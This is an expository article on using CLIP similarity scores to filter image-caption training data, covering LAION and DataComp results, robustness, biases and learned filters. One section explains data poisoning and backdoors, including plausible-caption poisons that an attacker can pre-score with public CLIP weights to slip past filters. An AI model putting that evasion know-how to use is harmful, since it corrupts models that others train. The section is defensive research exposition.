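# Selecting training data with CLIP: gains in robustness and generalisation, and exposure to poisoned samples

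## How CLIP compares images with text, and what selection and poisoning mean

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that measures how well text matches an image. OpenAI released it in January 2021. People who assemble training data for other models soon began using it to filter large collections of images with captions or labels, which OpenAI had not intended. They keep the samples where the image and text agree and discard the rest. Models trained on the remaining samples are often better. But the contents of the training set then depend on one public model, and anyone who wants to get harmful samples past it can download the same model.

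### Two encoders and one number

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. An encoder is a network that turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP that many studies use, the image encoder divides a picture into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and turns them into a single vector of 512 numbers. The text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length, so CLIP can compare any image with any text.

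CLIP compares an image vector with a text vector by cosine similarity. It scales both vectors to length 1, multiplies them number by number, and adds up the products. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For an image and its paired text, this number is called the CLIP score.

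Three dimensions are enough to see it work. Suppose the image encoder turns a photo of a dog into (0.8, 0.6, 0). The text encoder turns "a dog asleep on a sofa" into (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "cheap flights to Rome" into (0, 0.28, 0.96). All three vectors have length 1. Then:

- fitting caption: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96
- unfitting caption: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.28 + 0 × 0.96 ≈ 0.17

Real scores are much lower and closer together. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) never observed a negative value and generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4. So 0.3 is a good score, and a gap of 0.1 between two captions is large. Their metric multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to spread out the values, but "CLIP score" here means the plain cosine.

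### How the encoders learn to agree

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million unlabelled image-caption pairs from the web. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every caption. This gives N × N similarities, of which N belong to true pairs. Training adjusts the image and text encoders so that the true pairs score higher and the others score lower, which is why the method is called "contrastive".

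Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out the quantity that training makes as small as possible. With $x_i$ for the unit vector of image i and $y_i$ for that of its caption, it is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

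The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct caption for image i, out of all N captions. The second is the probability it gives to the correct image for caption i, out of all N images. If both probabilities were 1 for every pair, the logarithms would be 0 and the loss would be at its minimum.

The factor t, a temperature setting that the model learns during training, controls how much a difference in similarity matters. If two captions score 0.30 and 0.20 with an image, then at t = 1 the model gives the higher-scoring caption a probability of 52%. At t = 100, the maximum Radford and colleagues allowed, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1, so the model can separate captions sharply even though their scores fall in a narrow range.

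Two properties of this formula matter for anyone who uses the score as a filter. First, it assumes that every other caption in the batch is wrong for the image. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption noisy, since a batch may well contain two images of a dog on a sofa, and each caption would then fit both. Second, the formula depends only on differences between similarities, so adding the same amount to every similarity in the batch leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore gives a score of 0.3 no fixed meaning, and one should expect the scale to differ between CLIP models. In *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), the cut-off that keeps the best-scoring 30% of one web collection is 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14.

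The score is excellent for detecting gross mismatches between an image and its caption, but only decent for detecting small ones. Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of human-written captions, one of which was wrong for the image, and the right caption scored higher 99.3% of the time. The figure fell to 87.2% on a harder test, where the wrong caption differed from the true one by a single noun, such as "motorcycle" instead of "bicycle". Guessing would give 50%.

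### Classifying without training examples

The same two encoders can also classify images. To sort photos into dogs, cats and cars, a user writes a short text for each class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a car"), computes the three text vectors once, and assigns each photo to the class whose text vector is most similar to the photo's vector. This is called zero-shot classification because the model trains on no labelled examples of the task.

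The wording of these texts, or prompts, affects accuracy. Captions on the web are seldom a single word, and Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the label alone. They then combined 80 prompts per class and reached a zero-shot accuracy of 76.2%.

The CLIP score and the CLIP classifier are easy to confuse because both use the same cosine similarity. The score is an absolute number for one image and one text, while the classifier picks the highest-scoring of several texts. For example, a blurry dog photo might score 0.21 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.18 with "a photo of a cat". The classifier would label it correctly, but a filter with a threshold of 0.28 would discard it.

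### What there is to select from

The candidate pool is the set of samples available before selection, and the selection ratio is the share of that pool that is kept. CLIP-based selection works on two rather different kinds of pool.

The web is one source of image-text pairs. Labelling ImageNet by hand cost an estimated several million dollars, according to *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), whereas web pages supply images with text attached for almost nothing. The text is usually alt-text, a passage in the page's code meant to describe the image to people using screen readers or when the image fails to load. But Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text, and 10.9% of those with alt-text had something useless such as "blank". Many site owners also write alt-text to please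 search engines rather than to describe the picture. CLIP filtering is a simple remedy that computes a score for every pair and keeps only the pairs that score above a threshold.

The other kind of pool is a labelled dataset such as ImageNet or CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes). Its images have class labels but no captions, so the text has to be made from the labels. In *A CLIP-Powered Framework for Robust and Generalizable Data Selection*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2024) first adapt CLIP to the dataset, then compare each image with the text "A photo of [CLS]", where [CLS] is the class name. The similarity is their Semantic Alignment Score (SAS). They balance it against a Sample Diversity Score (SDS) to avoid selecting many near-identical, typical images of a class.

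The main reason to filter web data is noise. An image paired with unrelated text teaches the model nothing useful and may teach it something false. Filtering changes which samples the computing time is used on, but does not necessarily reduce that time. In the *DataComp* benchmark (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), every model trains on the same number of samples, counting repeats, so it goes through a dataset half the size twice as many times.

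With labelled datasets, reducing storage and training is a more important reason to select a subset. Much of the full set may be redundant, because the fiftieth similar photo of a goldfish adds little to the first forty-nine. Noise also matters, and Yang and colleagues argue that methods that use only the images handle it badly. An unusual photo of a goldfish and a photo of a cat mislabelled "goldfish" are both hard for a model to learn as goldfish, but only the first is worth keeping. Comparing each image with the text of its label helps to tell them apart.

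### Errors that someone makes on purpose

The errors described above, such as mislabelled images, are accidental, whereas poisoning is deliberate. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines poisoning as an attack during the training stage. Some attackers aim to ruin a model altogether, which the owner will probably notice. Targeted poisoning and backdoors are harder to spot because the model still works normally on almost all inputs.

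In **targeted poisoning**, an attacker adds training samples so that the model gets one chosen input wrong in a chosen way. For example, the attacker might want an image search to return a particular photo of a dog whenever people search for basketball.

A **backdoor** is a behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen **trigger**. The trigger can be a small patch in the corner of a picture, or an object. NIST describes researchers who poisoned face-recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. An office door controlled by such a system would still open for staff, but it would also open for any stranger wearing the trigger sunglasses.

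Those terms describe the attacker's goal, but a filter that compares images with text is affected by whether the two match. A **mismatched poison** has a text or label that does not fit its image, such as the dog photo with the caption "A photo of a kid playing with a basketball". A **plausible poison** has a text or label that fits. For example, an attacker could add a faint texture to photos of dogs and give each an accurate caption about a dog. If the texture appears only on dogs, a model may learn to treat it as a sign of "dog" and then mistake a car with the same texture for a dog.

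In datasets with class labels, researchers call such plausible poisoned samples clean-label. NIST instead defines the term by what the attacker controls, which is the training examples but not their labels. The two definitions usually agree, because a label that somebody else assigned in good faith tends to fit. Plausible labels help disguise the poisoned samples, but clean-label backdoors typically need more of them to work.

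NIST has documented poisoning attacks on live systems. In one case, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. In another, attackers submitted doctored ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. None of the cases NIST lists involves image-caption data. The evidence for poisoning with that kind of data comes from researchers attacking models they trained themselves.

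### Measuring an attack and a filter

The **attack success rate** is the share of attacked test inputs for which the model produces the output the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, researchers measure this by adding the trigger to many test images. Targeted poisoning concerns a single input, so testing one model shows only whether the attack worked on that model. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and reported the fraction on which the attack succeeded.

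Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, measure a filter's **poison recall**, the share of poisoned samples that it removes, and its **clean false-positive rate**, the share of clean samples that it removes by mistake. When the filter is really a selection method, the **enrichment factor** is also useful. This is the share of poison in the selected set divided by its share in the candidate pool.

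In an invented example, a pool holds a million image-text pairs, 1,000 of them poisoned, and a filter keeps the 300,000 pairs with the highest CLIP scores. If the poisoned captions don't match their images, those pairs score badly and the filter keeps 10 of them, but it keeps 900 if the captions are plausible enough to score well.

| | Mismatched poison | Plausible poison |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs kept | 10 | 900 |
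| Poison recall | 99% | 10% |
| Clean false-positive rate | 70% | 70% |
| Enrichment factor | 0.03 | 3 |

In the second case the filter has removed a hundred poisoned pairs and still made matters worse, in the sense that poison is now three times as common in the training data as it was in the pool. The clean false-positive rate gives no hint of this. It is about 70% either way, because a method that keeps 30% of the pool discards most clean data by design. (For a tool meant only to catch poison, 70% would be hopeless.)

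A high poison recall does not guarantee a low attack success rate, because a few remaining poisoned samples can be enough for an attack to work. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, removing only the poisoned samples that their filter had detected left an attack with a success rate of 79%, while removing every poisoned sample reduced it to 1.6%.

Dataset builders adopted the CLIP score to find accidental errors. A poisoned sample whose text doesn't match its image resembles such an error, so the score can be expected to catch many of these. It is unlikely to flag a poisoned sample whose text plausibly describes the image. CLIP's weights are also public, so an attacker can compute a sample's score before putting it online. Carlini and Terzis wrote in 2021 that the automated cleaning steps of the time "are not intended to be a security mechanism". Li and colleagues similarly argue about newer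 filters that a sample's quality is a separate matter from whether it pushes the model towards an attacker's goal, and that the CLIP score addresses only quality.

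## Filtering web image-caption pairs by CLIP score

A CLIP filter is meant to remove mismatched pairs from a web crawl. Gadre and colleagues give the example of a photo of a bicycle captioned "IMG_2187.jpg". The best-known product of such filtering is LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion pairs that the non-profit group LAION released in 2022. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on subsets of LAION-5B.

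### From crawl to training set

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they built it:

1. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive whose recent snapshots each cover about 3 billion web pages. They collected the address and alt-text of every image that had alt-text, and detected the language of each text.
2. They downloaded the images, using about 300 small cloud machines in parallel.
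3. They dropped pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, along with images that were redundant, too large or potentially malicious.
4. They encoded each remaining image and text and computed the CLIP score, using OpenAI's ViT-B/32 for English and a multilingual version for everything else.
5. They removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26.

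The last step removed about 90% of roughly 50 billion images. The remaining English pairs, 2.32 billion in total, are called LAION-2B. LAION published links and captions rather than images, so anyone training on the collection has to download the images.

These thresholds are now mostly of historical interest. LAION used ViT-B/32 because OpenAI had not yet released its larger CLIP models when the work began. Many later filters use the larger ViT-L/14 and keep a fixed fraction of the pool instead of applying a fixed threshold. With a fixed threshold, the fraction kept varies from pool to pool. LAION's two cut-offs kept about 12% of its crawl, while a cut-off of 0.28 with the same model keeps about 30% of the pool that Gadre and colleagues assembled a year later. The two groups cleaned their crawls differently before scoring, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, ranking the pairs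 by score and keeping the top of the list is a better way to build a dataset of a certain size.

### Changing the data and nothing else

To measure how much the filter helps, one has to train the same model in the same way on filtered and unfiltered data. The DataComp benchmark does this by fixing the candidate pool, the training code and the number of samples seen during training, so participants choose only which pairs to keep.

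The pool comes from Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022. Gadre and colleagues tried to download about 40 billion images and got 16.8 billion. They removed unsafe content (about 19% of the pairs) and near-copies of test images, so that models would not be tested on images they had trained on. They then drew 12.8 billion of the remaining pairs at random and published the image links, the captions and a hash of each image to reveal later tampering.

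The benchmark has four scales, with pools of 12.8 million, 128 million, 1.28 billion and 12.8 billion pairs. At each scale, the number of samples seen during training equals the size of the pool. Training takes 4 hours on one GPU at the smallest scale and 81 hours on 512 GPUs at the largest. The benchmark then tests each model on 38 tasks without further training. Most are classification tasks, on images ranging from pets to satellite views, and a few are retrieval tasks, such as finding the right caption for a photo.

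These are the results at the largest scale, in per cent:

| Training data | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Six ImageNet shifts | Retrieval | All 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 61.2 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| LAION-2B rule (English, above 0.28) | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 63.7 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 65.5 | 58.8 | 65.0 |
| Top 30%, also passing an image filter | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 67.9 | 60.8 | 66.3 |

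Discarding 70% of the data raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.1 percentage points. The image filter in the last row groups the pool's English-captioned images into 100,000 clusters by their CLIP image vectors, and keeps a cluster only if it is the nearest to at least one ImageNet training image. The filter therefore favours pictures that resemble ImageNet, which probably explains why it adds 2.8 points on ImageNet but only 1.3 on the average of all tasks.

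This gain can't be credited to filtering alone, because the filter is itself a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million other pairs. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* that selecting data with it also passes on some of what it has learned. The comparison with the unfiltered pool doesn't account for that earlier training. Still, the new model can't simply be a copy of the old one, because OpenAI's ViT-L/14 reaches 75.5% on ImageNet, while a model of the same design, trained with the same compute on the best filtered dataset, reaches 79.2%.

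### Why about 30%

If the number of samples seen is fixed at the size of the pool, a model given 30% of the pool trains on each pair about 3.3 times, and one given 10% trains on each pair 10 times. Without the repeats, a smaller set would also mean a shorter training run, and the results would mix the effect of better data with the effect of less training.

At the second-largest scale, Gadre and colleagues varied the share kept, ranking the pairs by ViT-L/14 score:

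| Share kept | Passes over the data | ImageNet | All 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 52.8 | 48.6 |
| 20% | 5 | 57.0 | 52.1 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 57.8 | 52.9 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 56.4 | 52.9 |
| 50% | 2 | 54.8 | 52.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 45.9 | 43.7 |

A looser CLIP-score threshold lets in more mismatched pairs, while a tighter one leaves less variety and more repetition. Random subsets isolate the second effect, because random selection doesn't improve quality. A random half of this pool gave 45.3% on ImageNet, nearly as good as the whole pool, a random quarter gave 44.7%, and a random tenth gave 42.6%.

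Performance fell by about 2 points when the random subset shrank from a quarter to a tenth of the data, but by 5 points when the CLIP-filtered subset shrank from the top 30% to the top 10%. Repetition doesn't seem to explain all of the larger drop. The rest may be because the highest-scoring pairs are not the most useful. *InfCLIP* (Ki and Chung, 2026) sorted a dataset by CLIP score, cut it into windows that each held 10% of the pairs, and trained a model on each. Windows from the middle of the ranking did better than the top window, where a pair can be trivial (such as a plain object and its name) or one of many like it.

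In another of their tests, a model trained on all of CC3M, a set of about 3 million pairs, reached 16.4% on ImageNet. Removing the top-scoring tenth reduced this to 14.9%, and removing a random tenth reduced it to 15.0%, so the top tenth helped barely more than a random one. However, CC3M's makers had already cleaned it, which left fewer gross mismatches for a filter to find. The top pairs also don't seem to do harm. When Gadre and colleagues dropped the best-scoring 1%, 2% or 5% from a top-30% selection at the two smaller scales, the results hardly changed.

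Keeping 30% of pairs is a popular choice, but other fractions can perform about as well. In the table above, the average over all 38 tasks barely changes from 30% to 50%. At the largest scale, keeping 25% did slightly better on ImageNet (76.8%) and slightly worse on average.

The best share to keep also depends on training length. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) compares cuts by ViT-L/14 score at several training lengths. With 32 million samples seen, keeping the top 10% to 20% gave the best models and keeping the top 40% gave the worst. With 640 million, the order was reversed, because good pairs lose their value as they repeat. Similarly, after ten times the usual training on DataComp's smallest pool, the unfiltered data scored 10.2% on ImageNet, the top 50% scored 10.4%, and the top 30% scored only 8.8%. A top-30% cut therefore suits DataComp's own budget, where the number of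 samples seen equals the pool size, but a longer run on the same pool may need a looser cut.

An alternative is to give good pairs more weight without discarding the others. Nicolicioiu and colleagues train a CLIP model from scratch, pause at intervals to score all the data with it, and double the weight of the top 30% or 40% for the next round. On DataComp's smallest pool, with eight times the usual training, this did better than both weighting all the data equally and training only on the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP selected. The result shows that filtering can work without a separately pretrained model. However, such a long run puts a strict filter at a disadvantage, because the model would see each pair about 27 times if only 30% were kept.

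### Better accuracy, the same robustness

DataComp includes six test sets that measure how well a model recognises ImageNet classes under distribution shift. One contains black-and-white sketches, another paintings and other renditions, and a third household objects against unusual backgrounds. Keeping the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score raised average accuracy on these sets from 61.2% to 65.5%, and adding the image filter raised it to 67.9%. Accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by about as much, so robustness, measured as the gap between the two, barely changed. The gap was 11.1 points without filtering, 10.9 with the top 30%, and 11.3 with both filters.

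The gap alone is a poor measure, because it tends to change as models improve. At DataComp's second-largest scale it widened from 8.1 to 12.3 points with the same two filters. Researchers therefore use **effective robustness**, which Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, define as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

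Here f is the model under test, and β is a curve fitted to many ordinary models trained on ImageNet. The curve gives the expected accuracy under the shift for a model with a given ImageNet accuracy. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of the test set, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. If an ordinary model and a CLIP model both get 75% on ImageNet, but the ordinary model gets 63% on ImageNetV2 and the CLIP model gets 69%, the CLIP model's effective robustness is 6 points.

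By this measure, the choice of filter made little difference. When Gadre and colleagues plotted accuracy under shift against ImageNet accuracy, the models trained with their different filters lay along a single line, above the line for ImageNet-trained models. Better filtering therefore improves a model's accuracy on sketches, but only by as much as its improvement on ordinary photos would predict.

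Fang and colleagues tested five possible reasons why CLIP models lie above the ImageNet line: the size of the training set, its distribution, language in training, text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss. For one experiment, they found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained a CLIP model on the pictures with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with class labels. The CLIP model was no more robust than the classifier. They ruled out size by citing earlier work in which training on random subsets changed accuracy but not effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the distribution, since CLIP's web images are more diverse than ImageNet's. Language helps indirectly, because captions let a model learn from varied images that nobody has sorted into classes.

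I would expect a filter to matter for robustness, then, if it made the images much more or less diverse.

Gadre and colleagues compared subsets of a single crawl, and evidently none of the filters changed its diversity enough to have a visible effect. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a similar result for four ViT-L/14 models trained on differently curated datasets. Their failure rates on artistic renditions ranged only from 6.3% to 9.5%, though the rates differed more when the test altered hue or brightness.

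*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question. The models that Fang and colleagues trained on captioned ImageNet pictures reached at most about 32% accuracy on ImageNet, so the result may not fully apply to much stronger models.

### Where filtering helps less

Retrieval gains less than classification. At DataComp's largest scale, the top-30% cut added 4.1 points on ImageNet but 1.9 on retrieval, and the older LAION-2B rule did best on retrieval, with a gain of 5.1. At the next scale down, keeping only the top 10% raised ImageNet accuracy by 7 points and slightly lowered retrieval. Simple rules about language, caption length and image size, with no CLIP score at all, beat the top-30% cut there by 48.0% to 46.6%. A likely reason is that the main retrieval tests use English sentences, and both the LAION-2B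 rule and the simple rules keep only English captions. (High-scoring pairs are more often English anyway, so a CLIP cut does some of this unasked.)

Combining the CLIP score with an image filter worked best at the largest scale but did badly at the smallest, where it reached 3.9% on ImageNet, against 5.1% for the CLIP score alone. The combined method kept about 11% of the pairs at both scales, so they repeated equally often, but this left 1.4 billion different pairs at the largest scale and only 1.4 million at the smallest. Results from random subsets suggest that this difference matters. Keeping a random tenth of the pool cut ImageNet accuracy by more than half at the smallest scale, from 2.5% to 1.0%, but by only 3 percentage points in a pool a hundred times larger.

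On some tasks, no filter made a visible difference. On five of the 38 tasks, which involve counting objects, judging distances or recognising tumour tissue, every model did little better than guessing. On Dollar Street, a set of photos of household items from around the world, Gadre and colleagues found that models with higher average accuracy had a larger shortfall on pictures from the poorest homes.

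### Use in 2025 and 2026

Learned filters have since beaten these results, but the plain CLIP score remains in wide use. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, call it the "predominant" method for filtering captioned images, and Ki and Chung described image-text alignment as the most common criterion in November 2026. Speed is no longer much of a reason to use it, since Wang and colleagues' filter, a small language model that also takes images, processes 130 samples per second, against 128 for the CLIP score on the same hardware. Their filter can also judge documents with several images and long passages of text, which the CLIP score is not suited to.

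The top-30% cut is now the baseline that new filtering methods try to beat. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, used it as the strongest baseline on DataComp's smallest scale. They let Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, write and revise its own filters over ten rounds, and the agent clearly beat the baseline. Comparisons with the 2023 figures are becoming less exact because the pool consists of links, some of which no longer work. Nicolicioiu and colleagues could download only 11.49 million of the pool's 12.8 million pairs.

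Newer pipelines often combine the CLIP score with other criteria. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) first uses the score to make a coarse cut that keeps 70% of the pairs, then reduces the set to 50% with a finer test of individual phrases. The pipeline in *TuringViT* (2026) also measures how well a caption fits its own image compared with other images, and how informative the text is.

According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the LAION datasets are still the most common choice for reproducing CLIP with open data. Those who use LAION-5B train on pairs that passed LAION's original filter, a similarity threshold of 0.28 or 0.26 under a small CLIP model from 2021.

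## Errors of the raw score and the filters built to correct them

A pair's CLIP score depends on more than whether the caption describes the picture. Words printed in the image can greatly raise the score, and captions in languages other than English tend to score lower. Newer filters replace the model that computes the score, compare each pair with other pairs, or use a target task to learn which pairs are useful. Several clearly beat the raw score, but bad data can degrade a filter that learns from data.

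### Text inside the picture

CLIP can match an image to its alt-text using only the words printed in the image, as when a picture of a book cover is captioned with the book's title. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-recognition model over nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B and found text in 54.6% of them. In about 60% of the images with text, the caption repeated at least one printed word exactly.

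To see how much this affects the score, they painted over the text and scored the pairs again with ViT-B/32. The mean fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over randomly chosen areas, with shapes borrowed from the text in other images, lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words. (For some pairs the score went up, because the text had been a distraction, such as a name on a bag.)

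CLIP can give an image a high score just because it contains the text of the caption. Lin and colleagues also made images of a single word on a blank background, and these scored 0.317 on average with the same word as caption. LAION's cut-off for English was 0.28, so an image of only the word "bicycle", captioned "bicycle", would typically have passed. With a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, the average rose to 0.368. A filter that lets such pairs through may therefore produce models with a stronger version of this bias.

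Pairs like these make poor training data. Lin and colleagues sorted pairs by how far the score fell when they removed the text, then trained a small model on 3 million pairs from each group:

| Fall in score without the text | Mean CLIP score | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (score rises) | 0.319 | 18.1 |
| 0 or more | 0.339 | 12.6 |
| 0.1 or more | 0.351 | 4.1 |
| 0.2 or more | 0.360 | 1.7 |
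| 0.3 or more | 0.376 | 0.9 |

Models perform worse as the average CLIP score of their training data rises. This may partly explain why the top-scoring tenth of a dataset is often not the most useful.

Text in an image is not harmful in itself. Training on images whose captions repeated none of the text they contained gave 19.3% accuracy, close to the 20.4% from a random sample. Removing every image with text can also weaken a model's ability to read. Lin and colleagues trained a different kind of model, one that answers questions about pictures, and tested it on questions that require reading. It got 13.7% right when trained without images containing text, 15.4% when trained on a random sample and 19.1% when trained only on images containing text.

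T-MARS, a filter from 2023, therefore leaves the images in the pool and changes only how it scores them. The filter finds the text in each image, masks it, and computes the CLIP score of what remains (Xu, Xu and colleagues, *Devil in the Number*, 2023). A poster can still pass if the rest of the picture fits the caption.

Yu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, get a similar effect without a text detector by mirroring each image before scoring it. OpenAI trained CLIP without mirrored images, so the model recognises mirrored writing poorly, but it can still recognise mirrored objects such as dogs. At its best setting, the mirrored score filtered data better than the ordinary score.

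They also noticed that models trained on data from DataComp's standard filters were bad at recognising digits, and suspected that CLIP filtering had removed many images containing digits. They added 1.6 million such images to their selection. Accuracy on two digit-recognition tasks rose from 12.2%, barely better than guessing, to 30.4%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.9% to 31.8%. When the number of training samples is fixed, images added for one task replace images that help with another.

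### Numbers in captions

Xu and colleagues argue that numbers in a caption also distort the score, often lowering it. Product names and page counters such as "(View 18 of 50)" are common in alt-text, and CLIP handles them erratically. For one photo of a Samsung phone, a caption with the wrong model number scored highest, above the correct one. But the caption with no number scored lowest, which seems to conflict with the claim that numbers often lower the score.

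Their filter deletes bracketed text and any word containing a digit, then scores the remaining text. On DataComp's smallest pool, it did slightly worse than the plain score when both kept 30% of the pairs (4.8% against 5.0% on ImageNet) and slightly better when both kept 40% (4.6% against 4.5%). If numbers usually lowered the score, deleting them should have let more captions with numbers into the top 30%, but the share of these captions fell from 48.6% to 45.1%. There is fairly good evidence that numbers make the score unreliable, but only weak evidence that they generally lower it.

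### Whose pictures the filter removes

Hong and colleagues audited the top-30% filter on DataComp's smallest pool. They compared groups by **pass rate**, the share of a group's pairs that the filter keeps.

English captions pass the filter much more often than captions in other languages. In a sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5% of the captions were in English, and 48% of those passed. Since about 30% of all pairs pass, this implies a rate of about 20% for the other languages together, and English makes up about 57% of the pairs that pass. This is expected, since OpenAI trained CLIP mainly on English text. Websites from non-Western countries also had lower pass rates, and the gap shrank but did not always disappear when Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions.

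Amazon's face-analysis service, which guesses gender and age, was run on about 11,000 images with a single face. It labelled 42% more images as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more among those that passed the filter. Girls passed more often than boys, but older women passed less often than older men. A second method, which compared each face with a database of people who had stated their own gender and race, gave pass rates of 28% for men and 25% for women.

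Among faces classed by race with the same method, those classed as Asian had the lowest pass rate, followed by White, Latino and Black, so the filter did not favour the largest group in every respect. Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity terms.

Stock-photo sites, which sell their images, had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next category. Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace for worksheets, also ranked near the top. Stock photos tend to come with careful descriptions, and worksheets contain a lot of printed text, which may also help them pass the filter.

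The CLIP score removed most of the explicit captions in the sample, but it is not a safety filter. Hong and colleagues found 211 sexually explicit texts that had survived DataComp's own safety filter, and 11 of them also passed the CLIP filter. They estimate that between 250,000 and 450,000 such texts would pass in the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs.

These figures show what the filter keeps, but not why. Software guessed the gender, age and race labels, and it makes mistakes. Some groups may also appear more often on websites with good alt-text, so even an unbiased measure of fit could give them higher pass rates. Whatever the reason, a model that uses the filtered pairs is trained on a different mix of people and places than the pool contains.

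### Training a model to be a filter

The most direct correction is to keep the cosine similarity but compute it with a better model. Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, use the term "data filtering network" for any neural network that decides, one sample at a time, what to keep. (Alex Fang also led the 2022 study of robustness described earlier.) Their best network is a CLIP model of the small ViT-B/32 size, which they built and used as follows:

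1. They started from OpenAI's weights and trained on 357 million image-text pairs with captions that people had checked.
2. They trained further on two sets of carefully captioned photos and on ImageNet, with class names turned into captions.
3. They scored every pair in DataComp's largest pool and kept the top 15%, about 2 billion pairs.

A model trained on those pairs reached 81.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for DataComp's own best filter with the same training budget. Adding the 357 million checked pairs to the training set made almost no difference (81.3%). These high-quality pairs were evidently more useful for training the filter than for training the model directly, at least once the filter had learned from them.

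Fang and colleagues found no relationship between a CLIP model's accuracy as a classifier and its quality as a filter. They filtered the same pool with many CLIP models, and one with ImageNet accuracy 30% below that of OpenAI's models filtered equally well. Yu and colleagues similarly gained nothing by switching to a much larger and more accurate CLIP model.

The type of network used as the filter matters more. Fang and colleagues trained several filters on CC12M, a public set of about 12 million captioned images, and compared them on DataComp's medium pool, its second smallest. A model trained on the pairs chosen by a CLIP filter reached 28.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy was 23.7% with a filter that scores a pair by how well it can reconstruct hidden parts of the image and caption, and 20.3% with one that only judges whether an image looks like those in CC12M.

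The extra training on captioned photos and ImageNet in step 2 helped mainly with ImageNet. At the second-largest scale, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%, but the average over all 38 tasks rose only from 55.0% to 56.0%. Many later filters also learned from ImageNet's training images, so their ImageNet results tend to overstate how much they help on other tasks.

### Comparing each pair with other pairs

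Some captions score fairly well with almost any image, and some images with almost any caption. A filter with a fixed threshold can't distinguish pairs containing them from pairs whose caption specifically matches the image. The 2024 method negCLIPLoss corrects for this by comparing a pair's score with the scores its image and caption get in other combinations, as Shechter and Carmon (2025) describe in *Filter Like You Test*.

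It does so with the loss that CLIP was trained on. If one takes pair i's part of that loss, reverses the sign and divides by t, the result is

$$x_i\cdot y_i-\frac{1}{2t}\left(\log\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}+\log\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary CLIP score. The bracketed term is large if image i also fits other captions in the batch, or if caption i also fits other images, so the formula subtracts more from the scores of such pairs.

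In an invented example with t = 100 and batches of three pairs, pair A scores 0.30, but its image scores 0.29 with both other captions, and its caption scores 0.29 with both other images. Pair B scores 0.27, but its image and caption score 0.20 with the other captions and images. The plain score ranks A first, but negCLIPLoss ranks B first because the model gives B's caption a 99.8% probability of belonging to its image, compared with 58% for A's.

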